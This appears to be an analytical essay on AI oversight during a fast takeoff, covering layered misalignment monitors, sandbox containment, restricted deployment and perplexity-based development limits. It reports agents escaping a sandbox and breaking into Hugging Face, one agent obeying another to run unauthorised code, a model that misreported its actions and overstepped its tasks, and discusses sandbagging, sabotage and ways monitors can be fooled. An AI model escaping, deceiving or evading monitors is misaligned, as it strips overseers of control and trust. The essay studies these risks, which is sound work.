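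This is partly good news, because a company can turn on a monitor much faster than it can make a neural network understandable. On 29 October, OpenAI reported that it had replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

Diario TI, a technology news site, points out that OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. An incident that has already happened is also easier to detect. For its investigation in August, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at catching that kind of behaviour. If the monitors in the replay benefited from this, the 30-minute figure would be too optimistic for a new kind of escape.

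Somebody also has to act on an alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the replay, this would have stopped the agents about an hour after they escaped, more than 29 hours before they reached Hugging Face. That margin depends on how fast the agents work. If they worked about 30 times as fast and the response still took an hour, they would reach Hugging Face at about the time the responders stopped them.

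A case in September provides better evidence because OpenAI's monitors had to detect it as it happened. During a training run, a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning. In July, the company had taken days to react to a similar incident. But this is only one success, and outsiders don't know how many other escapes the monitors missed.

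### Inspection at AI speed

The main reply to the worry about speed is that AI can do the inspecting. Only the ratio L/D matters in the formula for delay, so if AI speeds up both progress and audits tenfold, auditors are no further behind than before. Most inspection of AI systems is digital, and GovAI suggests that attacks and defences could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity.

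AI inspectors can help oversight keep pace only to the extent that the whole audit can be automated. Suppose a three-month audit includes two weeks of human decisions. If AI does the other ten weeks' work in one week, the audit takes three weeks. If capability doubles every month, the audit's findings will then be about as far behind as those of a three-month audit would be if capability doubled every four months. Even faster AI inspectors could save at most one more week, unless people also make their decisions faster.

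OpenAI is already trying automated inspection on a large scale. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system much like the one Shah and colleagues proposed. According to Diario TI, it works as follows:

- Layer 0: probes look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
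- Layer 1: a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
- Layer 2: an investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment.
- Layer 3: for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. People then respond to the alerts that remain.

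According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced training runs and the Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which matters because an agent can do a lot in a single long turn.

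Layers can greatly reduce the number of alerts. In the example with 720,000 transcripts, the probes could play the part of the original monitor and pass on about 7,200 alerts. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag, which would add about 35,600 transcripts. If the reviewer and then the investigator each catch 95% of dangerous cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, the numbers are roughly:

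| After | Dangerous transcripts still flagged | False alarms | Time for people to check them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes | 9.5 | 7,200 | 1,200 hours |
| Reviewer | 9.0 | 430 | 73 hours |
| Investigator | 8.6 | 4 | 2 hours |

People now have about two hours of work a day instead of 150 shifts. But the company misses about 1.4 dangerous transcripts a day instead of 0.5, because each layer wrongly clears a few. The calculation also assumes that the layers make independent mistakes. If the investigator repeated half of the reviewer's false alarms, people would have nearly 40 hours of checking to do.

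The random sample is there to catch behaviour that the probes don't recognise. If the probes miss a certain kind of misbehaviour completely, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n cases is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a reviewer checks a random 5% of an AI system's actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one case of a bad behaviour is 5% if it happens once, 51% if it happens 14 times and 90% if it happens 45 times. The reviewer must also recognise the behaviour. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover a new bad habit but a poor way to prevent a single catastrophic act.

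Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The company, which sells interpretability tools, reports building probes that detect this signal in real time with little compute. If that result holds up on other companies' models, overseers could use such probes on every transcript, even in a much faster takeoff.

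AI may also speed up research on better inspection tools. GovAI cites *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, an April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, as a case where AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. "Weak-to-strong" refers to a weaker supervisor training a stronger model, as people would be doing during a takeoff. The result is encouraging, but automated research works best where success is easy to measure. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether an inspection method would expose a model that is trying to hide something, so AI systems could produce many methods that look good but fail on such models.

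### Who inspects the inspectors

An AI inspector can fail because it isn't capable enough, is itself misaligned, or is misled by the system it is inspecting. Anyone who uses one AI to check another then has to decide whether to trust the inspector. GovAI considers the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. According to The Stack, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI nevertheless expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and hopes this will let its safeguards keep up with capability.

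In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but it complied after another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. An inspector built from a similar model might be just as easy to persuade, and it would be reading long arguments from the system under suspicion. Consistent with this, the UK AISI found that a monitor missed more violations when it also saw the chain of thought.

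But other agents in the incident refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of similar models therefore don't always make the same mistake, so asking several of them could help a little.

People can also limit how much they need to trust an inspector. When it raises an alarm, it can point to a line in a log or a change in a file, which a person can check without trusting the inspector. A clean report gives people nothing to check, but they can estimate how often such reports are wrong by planting violations in the traffic. If an inspector finds all of 60 planted violations, people can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of violations of that kind. OpenAI similarly tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has red teams try to defeat the monitors.

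These tests end the regress only for violations that resemble the planted ones. A misaligned inspector that recognised the planted cases could report them all and ignore the real ones. People would also have to repeat the tests for every new inspector, which takes time they may not have. An older, weaker model is less likely to be capable of this deception, but it may also be less able to understand what a newer model is doing. In a slow takeoff, an inspector a few months older than the system it inspects might be almost as capable, but in a fast one it could be far less capable.

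In a fast takeoff, people would have to decide in advance how much to rely on AI inspectors and what to do when they disagree. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET proposes having many language models read a company's logs continuously and put together signs of an attack. He says there is too much information for any one person to handle, but he doesn't think AI is the whole solution. The July incident supports both points, because OpenAI's monitors could have read the logs, but somebody first had to decide to turn them on.

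### Does transparency help only if takeoff is gradual?

AI safety researchers were already debating in 2019 whether transparency work would pay off only if takeoff was gradual. There is a good case that it would, because a gradual takeoff gives people time to learn from weak models before strong ones arrive. In a fast takeoff, they might get to do this once or not at all.

A fast takeoff doesn't have to start soon. If it is years away, people can use that time to build tools, automate them and test them on existing models, so during the takeoff they will mostly need the tools to be fast and reliable. Whether the takeoff starts soon or later, the research most likely to help is on methods that need little computing power, work on a new model with little adjustment and produce evidence that a person can check quickly. A detailed account of how one model works is much less useful if that model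 is obsolete within weeks.

Transparency can also be much less effective in a fast takeoff and still prevent as much harm. Suppose the risk of losing control is 10% in a gradual takeoff and 50% in a fast one. Transparency then lowers the risk by five percentage points whether it removes half of it in the gradual case or a tenth of it in the fast one. These numbers are invented, and a tenth may be too optimistic if all the inspectors share a blind spot. But someone who thinks transparency is useless in a fast takeoff has to argue that it would remove almost none of the risk, and the replay of the Hugging Face incident suggests that even a half-hour warning can come in time if somebody is ready to act on it.

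## Restricting deployment when a system is opaque

The reasoning behind constrained deployment, one of Ngo's four factors, is that even if people have little idea what a system will do, they can still limit what it is able to do. Restricting what it can reach reduces how much they need to know about it. For example, a half-hour warning is far more useful if the system can't do much damage in half an hour.

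*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small example of restricted deployment. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in an office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and offered to deliver goods in person. Nobody had to foresee or understand these failures to limit the damage, because Claude controlled only a small shop and could lose only small sums. In a later trial with better models and oversight tools, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Its behaviour in one office did not reliably predict its behaviour in another, but the damage was small in both.

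### A visitor to the Stone Age

Ngo doubts that one modern human could take over the Stone Age world, and part of his reason is how little the visitor could do there with their knowledge. *AGI safety from first principles* lists four constraints:

- They could be in only one place at a time.
- They couldn't travel quickly, or even send messages quickly.
- They would be vulnerable to accidents.
- They would find very little infrastructure to use.

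The people around the visitor would have no idea what a modern human was planning, but these constraints would protect them anyway.

None of the four applies to software by default. A trained model can run in thousands of places, and its copies can exchange messages almost instantly. If one machine fails, the copies on other machines keep running. A misaligned system could also use plenty of existing infrastructure, including data centres, online payments and people who take work over the internet. Ngo thinks that once a superintelligence can copy itself freely, intuitions about what a "single AGI" could do become outdated, and it makes more sense to think of it as a second species.

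Developers who want the protection Stone Age people would have had must therefore recreate it. They can cap the number of copies, cut the system off from networks, keep a reliable way to shut it down, and give it no tools or accounts. Unlike the visitor's constraints, which would hold without any effort, these restrictions hold only while the software works and people keep enforcing them.

The thought experiment may also understate what one visitor could do. Someone who stayed for years could learn the language, impress people with useful inventions and gain followers, all without leaving the valley. An AI that can only talk might likewise gain influence through the people who listen to it.

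### What people need to know before granting access

The table compares three permissions that an operator might give an AI system.

| Permission | Main route to harm | What overseers need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | People act on a bad answer | Whether they can check an answer before relying on it |
| Acting in a closed environment | The system gets out, or people take flawed work out | Whether the environment can hold this system, and whether they can check its work |
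| Acting on the internet | The system does something that nobody can undo | How it will behave in situations nobody has tested, or whether they can stop it in time |

Ngo's example of a pre-approved action is answering questions. Mathematicians can safely use a formally verified proof from a model they don't understand, but nobody can verify a business strategy or medical advice that way. An answer can also be a computer program that acts once someone runs it, so an operator who runs a model's code without reading it lets the model do much more than answer questions.

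In a closed environment, an agent might write and test software on a machine with no connection to anything else. If overseers know the agent can't escape, they don't need to know its goals to contain it. They do need to check the software before using it elsewhere. If developers train the agent there, any bad habits it learns will remain in its weights when it is used outside that environment.

An agent with internet access can send money, publish private data or contact strangers. Nobody can list every situation it might meet, so overseers need either good reasons to expect it to behave well in unfamiliar situations or monitors that can react before the harm is done. Understanding how the agent works would help most here, because test results cover only the situations that were tested.

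A rough calculation shows how quickly the need for evidence grows with access. Let D be the most damage a system could do in one task, and L the average loss per task that its owner will accept. If every failure causes the full damage, the owner needs to know that the chance of failure is below

L / D

An owner who accepts an average loss of $100 can give a task to a system that could lose at most $1,000, provided it fails less than 10% of the time. About 30 tests without a failure would be reasonable evidence of this. If the system could do $1 billion in damage, the chance of failure would have to be below one in ten million, and the owner would need about 30 million tests without a failure, all resembling real use. Since nobody can run that many tests for every task, the owner needs another reason to trust the system or has to restrict it to limit the damage it could do.

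The owner also has to know D, which depends on the system's abilities as well as its permissions. A system that can get around its restrictions can do more damage than they appear to allow.

### Restrictions cost money

Restricting a system usually makes it less useful, and users notice the difference. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes this tradeoff in a model that OpenAI decided not to release. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of giving up early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", but also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its authority while still letting it push through obstacles.

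Safeguards also stop legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the monitors on GPT-6 Astra may interrupt harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops if it is running in a product that another company has built with Astra.

Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A competitor that skips monitoring can therefore get about 20% more work from the same number of chips. A company that is ahead can probably accept this disadvantage, but one in a close race would be tempted to cut monitoring.

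According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, OpenAI has complained that its pause in training hurt it competitively, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Ngo expected developers to differ in how much they care about safety and in how well they can restrict their systems. People can't count on restrictions that only the most careful developer accepts, especially if that developer loses its lead as a result.

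### Containment has to hold against the system

Developers use software to keep an AI system in a closed environment, and software has flaws. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It can also build a working attack that starts in a web browser. Developers have reason to contain a model with these abilities, but much the same abilities make it hard to contain.

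The Stone Age visitor has to walk however clever they are, but an AI system confined to a sandbox (an isolated environment) might be able to get through the barriers with enough programming skill.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research environments, so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. This seems much better than asking people to guess what a model could do. But it shows only that the environment can contain models about as capable as the ones that tested it, and in a fast takeoff the next model might be much more capable. A misaligned tester might also not report weaknesses it finds.

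Overseers who restrict a system can know less about its goals, but they still need to know enough about the limits of its abilities. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests could mislead them about those limits. Such a model would be most dangerous when overseers were using the test results to decide how strong its sandbox should be.

### Systems that never leave the company

Keeping a model from customers doesn't slow a takeoff if the developer uses it to build the next one, yet most public debate about restriction concerns which customers can use a model. AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

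Internal models can harm people outside the company directly. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that publicly posted its benchmark results despite instructions to keep them private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared accidents with internal models to a new aeroplane falling on people on the ground during a test flight. Companies also test versions of their models without the usual safeguards, and an employee or a thief could misuse those versions.

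The worst internal failure might be a misaligned AI researcher sabotaging its work without escaping. It could alter a few numbers, bury an inconvenient result or steer its human colleagues towards an unproductive idea. A perfect sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the company wants the research and takes it out of the sandbox itself. To be safe by restriction alone, the company would have to stop using the AI for research that people can't check, which might be most of the research that makes a takeoff fast.

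Suggesting experiments seems to me the clearest case where restricting an AI can't replace understanding it. People can check a proof and often test a piece of code, but it is much harder to check whether an AI has suggested the best experiment it could.

Company rules only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level. A model at the "Critical" level also requires them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet Californian law and the EU's code of practice, covers external deployment but applies to internal use only in some cases.

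Other developers' policies have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Common elements include testing models during training and before and after deployment, and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has suitable safeguards. These commitments could limit internal use, but METR also lists updating the policy over time as a common element, so a company can weaken a commitment before it becomes hard to keep.

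In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety strategy still relied mainly on the argument that current models couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for Astra in cybersecurity, so it has to argue that Astra won't attempt serious harm or that people would stop it if it did.

The law has a related gap. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes that people can draw a clear boundary around a system at deployment and that its risks will stay fairly stable afterwards. This works reasonably well for a program that sorts job applications, but an agent can later take on new tasks and use new tools, so a description of what it could access at deployment may soon be out of date.

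### What the decisions of 2026 rested on

Judging by their explanations, the companies based their main decisions to restrict or release models in 2026 on tests of the models' ability and behaviour, or on whether containment had held. None of these decisions was based on an understanding of why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI uses probes of its models' activations to help with monitoring, but a probe can flag a suspicious pattern without explaining it.

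OpenAI's account of 18 November describes how the company decides what a model may reach. It has four layers of protection, and weighs alignment, monitoring, sandboxing and system-level controls (safeguards in the software around the model) differently at each of three stages:

- Research: the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, and frontier training takes place without live internet access. Sandboxing and monitoring matter most, because the company can't yet rely on the model's alignment.
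- Internal deployment: employees use the model for practical work. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, they can let it use more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI depends more on alignment and system-level controls, along with live monitoring.
- External deployment: people and organisations outside the company get access. Alignment and system-level controls remain important because the model has broad access.

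A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This order is sensible, since employees can't do much with a model that can't access anything. But it means OpenAI relaxes containment at the stage that matters most for a takeoff and relies more on alignment, for which its main evidence is the model's behavior in tests.

The company has also introduced safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. Each stage needs its own safety case, because an argument that a model is safe in a sandbox doesn't show that it is safe with access to a company's servers.

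In September, OpenAI called safety cases for training an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company thought it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. OpenAI's guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They combined alignment training with containment and monitoring, so they didn't depend on understanding a model's internals. The guidelines also recommended tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress, a useful check on behavioural evidence.

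By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Its new Control Room system can stop such a job within 35 seconds of an instruction, and blocks all the jobs if the system itself fails. Deciding to stop a job can take much longer, because responders have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The requirement is progress, but a safety case is only as reliable as the evidence for it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that even the full September proposal would be enough, though he thought it would be far better than existing practice.

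OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of its measured ability. Astra got a perfect score on one cybersecurity benchmark, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first. This part of the decision rests on fairly solid evidence, because a model can't easily fake an ability.

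The decision to release Astra at all rested more on its behaviour in tests. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Astra also never tried to get around a reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had focused on these qualities in training, and Astra shows more signs than GPT-5.6 Sol of suspecting that it is being tested. The results can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation that doesn't look like a test.

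The model also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help in one test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, action against abusive accounts and tighter limits for users it considers risky. It says its monitors can't replace good alignment as models become more capable, and it wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger the monitors.

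Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. OpenAI again based its decision on the model's behaviour, and still had to investigate what had caused the regression.

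Behavioural evidence against a model is more convincing than behavioural evidence in its favour. A misaligned model might behave well to pass a test, but it has little reason to fail one on purpose if failure means people won't deploy it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore better supported than its decision to release GPT-6 Astra.

Shelving the model kept one product from customers but did little to restrict the model's use in development. According to the Wall Street Journal interview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it.

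Earlier in the year, in July, OpenAI stopped internal use of the model that had posted its own benchmark results, and the company built new safeguards. It based this decision on the model's behaviour in real work, which is better evidence than a test. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who found it encouraging that the company had taken down a well-liked system even though this slowed its own progress. Mowshowitz also welcomed the decision, but he doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. He argues that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they fix only the latest symptom each time.

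OpenAI then paused training twice, mainly in response to failures of containment. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, partly to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. After a model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

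These pauses gave the company time to repair its sandboxes, but 11 days is very little time to learn why a model tried to leave one. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. That leaves open what evidence Anthropic wanted before it continued.

Even the longer delay is short compared with the time inspection may need. If AI's abilities double every three months and a pause delays all progress by its full length, an 11-day pause prevents growth of about 9%, and a six-week pause about 38%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because a company that pauses one kind of training can keep using its existing models for research.

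## Tying the pace of development to how well systems are understood

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on its own when to hold back training and when to resume. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers instead agree on a limit that none will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. They would then agree on further limits in the same way.

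According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), Pachocki had already argued for voluntary slowdowns in his 6 September essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). The November proposal adds a way to decide when a slowdown should start and end. This requires developers to measure both how capable a model is and how well people understand it, but Pachocki is much more specific about capability.

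### What Pachocki wants to measure

His main measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (lower is better). OpenAI reports its logarithm, the log-perplexity, which is about 1.39 for a perplexity of 4.

The table shows the scores Pachocki mentions. The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms. The "typical" probability is a geometric mean.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
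| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

An improvement of only 10 percentage points, from 37% to 47%, separates the first version of ChatGPT from models that can do research mathematics. Pachocki chose perplexity because he thinks that a model gets most of its latent abilities from pretraining and that later training mainly draws them out. Developers have also tracked perplexity for years, while most benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right. Perplexity also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model.

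That last advantage matters because he fears that AI could make a rapid run of discoveries about pretraining, conceivably as soon as 2027. Something similar happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it upgraded to the model at 0.76, and solutions started to arrive one after another. AI would also help with monitoring and alignment, but he doubts that they would improve fast enough to keep up. This hasn't happened yet, and he attributes most of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing power, with a smaller part due to automation.

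Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be. He doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and Exame points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he is proposing. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) notes that he also doesn't say when a limit might take effect.

### The missing milestone

The measure of understanding is much vaguer. Pachocki's only example of a milestone is "the development of a successor to CoT monitors", meaning a replacement for the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He doesn't say how to establish that a successor works.

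OpenAI's existing monitorability scores can't simply serve as the milestone, because most of them measure how much a monitor can infer from a model's written reasoning or actions, and the successor might read activations or use a method that doesn't exist yet. A usable milestone would have to specify the task and the acceptable error rate. For example, developers might have to show that a monitor catches 95% of the sabotage that outside testers plant in the strongest model's work, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 harmless transcripts. These numbers are invented, and a monitor could meet them and still miss kinds of sabotage that the testers hadn't thought of.

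Developers have to meet the milestone before they cross the limit, so they can only test the monitor on models that haven't crossed it. A monitor that works at a log-perplexity of 0.76 will probably still work at 0.74, but it might fail at 0.68. Taking small steps and retesting the monitor after each one would help, but it would take longer than one large step and make the rule more expensive to follow.

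The milestone for understanding deserves more work than the limit on development. Without a milestone, developers could either never cross the limit or cross it whenever they felt ready, which is close to what they do now. A good milestone would give companies a commercial reason to pay for research on understanding their systems, because they couldn't build the next model until they reached it.

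### Comparing scores and gaming them

The perplexities of different companies' models aren't directly comparable, partly because each company's tokenizer splits text differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 25 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another splits the same text into 20 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. The models predicted the text equally well even though the first has a lower perplexity, because log-perplexity is an average per token and the totals are equal (25 × 0.8 = 20 × 1.0 = 20).

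Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This divides the total by the length of the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = total negative log-probability / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models in the example get 20 / (0.693 × 100), or about 0.29.

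Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft happens to use the same tokenizer as OpenAI, and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test text a special case.

Scores also depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, so a company that trained mostly on novels would score badly even if its model were equally capable in other ways. If developers publish a common test text, it may end up in training data, and if one company keeps it secret, nobody else can check the scores. A neutral organisation could hold several private texts and run every company's base models on them, but the companies would have to give it access to models they haven't released.

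Companies would also have a reason to cheat. They want good scores on most benchmarks, but a company near the limit would want a worse score so that it could continue development. It could submit an older version of its model, or leave the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. The outside tester would therefore have to know which models the company has.

A company could improve its models under a perplexity limit without cheating, because perplexity doesn't measure the effects of anything done after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Except for GPT-4.5, which was larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and the switch to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, even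 though only GPT-5.2 could reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but he doesn't specify the others.

Even for pretraining, nobody knows how dangerous a given improvement is. Text is partly unpredictable, so a model's prediction error can't fall below some floor, but nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same improvement removes only about 17%. Pachocki expects small gains to produce larger leaps in intelligence as models get close to the floor, so equal reductions in error might not be equally safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error.

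Researchers who didn't help write the proposal see some value in the metric. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for limits on the pace of development. One of her colleagues, speaking for himself, thought it much better than limiting computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Perplexity is probably also harder to sandbag than tests of dangerous abilities, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token as well as it can. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

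Perplexity seems useful as an early warning but too narrow to be the only limit. Even before anyone works out how to compare companies, outsiders would learn from a sudden drop in one company's scores between successive models that a much stronger model was on the way.

### If one developer refuses

So far only one company backs the proposal. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in the essay or in TechCrunch's report on it that any other developer had agreed. Microsoft has since published a score and promised to share more, but publishing a score is much easier than accepting a limit.

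Suppose the leading company reaches the limit six months before a competitor that hasn't signed the agreement. The leader can wait six months without losing its lead. If the milestone takes two years, the competitor could spend the other 18 months building models beyond the limit, perhaps with weaker monitoring. The agreement would then have moved the most dangerous work to the company least willing to accept restrictions. It could still help if it slowed the race among the companies that signed, or if the competitor depended on copying their advances. A government could bind every company in its own country, but it would have the same problem with companies abroad.

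Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a different kind of limit in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that the risks were too great for development to continue at its current pace. His plan combined shared safety standards with a cap on how fast AI could advance unchecked, according to a TechCrunch summary quoted by The Vanguard USA. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

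The difference between limiting a level and limiting a rate matters most when safety research goes badly. If researchers made no progress on monitoring for two years, a rate limit would still allow AI to improve slowly during that time, while Pachocki's limit would allow no improvement beyond the agreed level. But Pachocki's limit would achieve nothing if the milestone were too easy, and a rate limit slows everyone down even if nobody can define a good milestone. Developers could combine the two.

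Anthropic hadn't published its own perplexity scores when Mowshowitz wrote about OpenAI's. It has said it prefers tests of capability, but he complains that it hasn't named a specific one. He also suggests that Anthropic may have been silent for legal reasons, since it had recently sold shares to the public and US securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic stated that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That may reassure investors, but it makes the call sound less like a commitment.

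President Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. People who share this view worry that a country that slows down will lose its lead and delay AI's benefits, perhaps without making the world safer if other countries carry on. This is a serious objection to a limit that binds only one country, but a weaker one to measuring perplexity or testing monitors, neither of which slows development much. Do Rosario reports that Democratic gains in the November midterm elections could lead to a new attempt at AI safety rules and a clash with Trump over them.

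### Letting outsiders check

Both sides of that dispute can support outside evaluation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies, experts and the Trump administration have all promoted it as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. A shared limit would also need outside evaluation. OpenAI's perplexity scores come from private models and private code, so outsiders can't repeat most of the measurements. If a company could certify for itself that it had met the milestone, it would be deciding whether its most valuable project could go ahead.

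METR and Redwood Research tried this kind of evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to reveal that it had done so.

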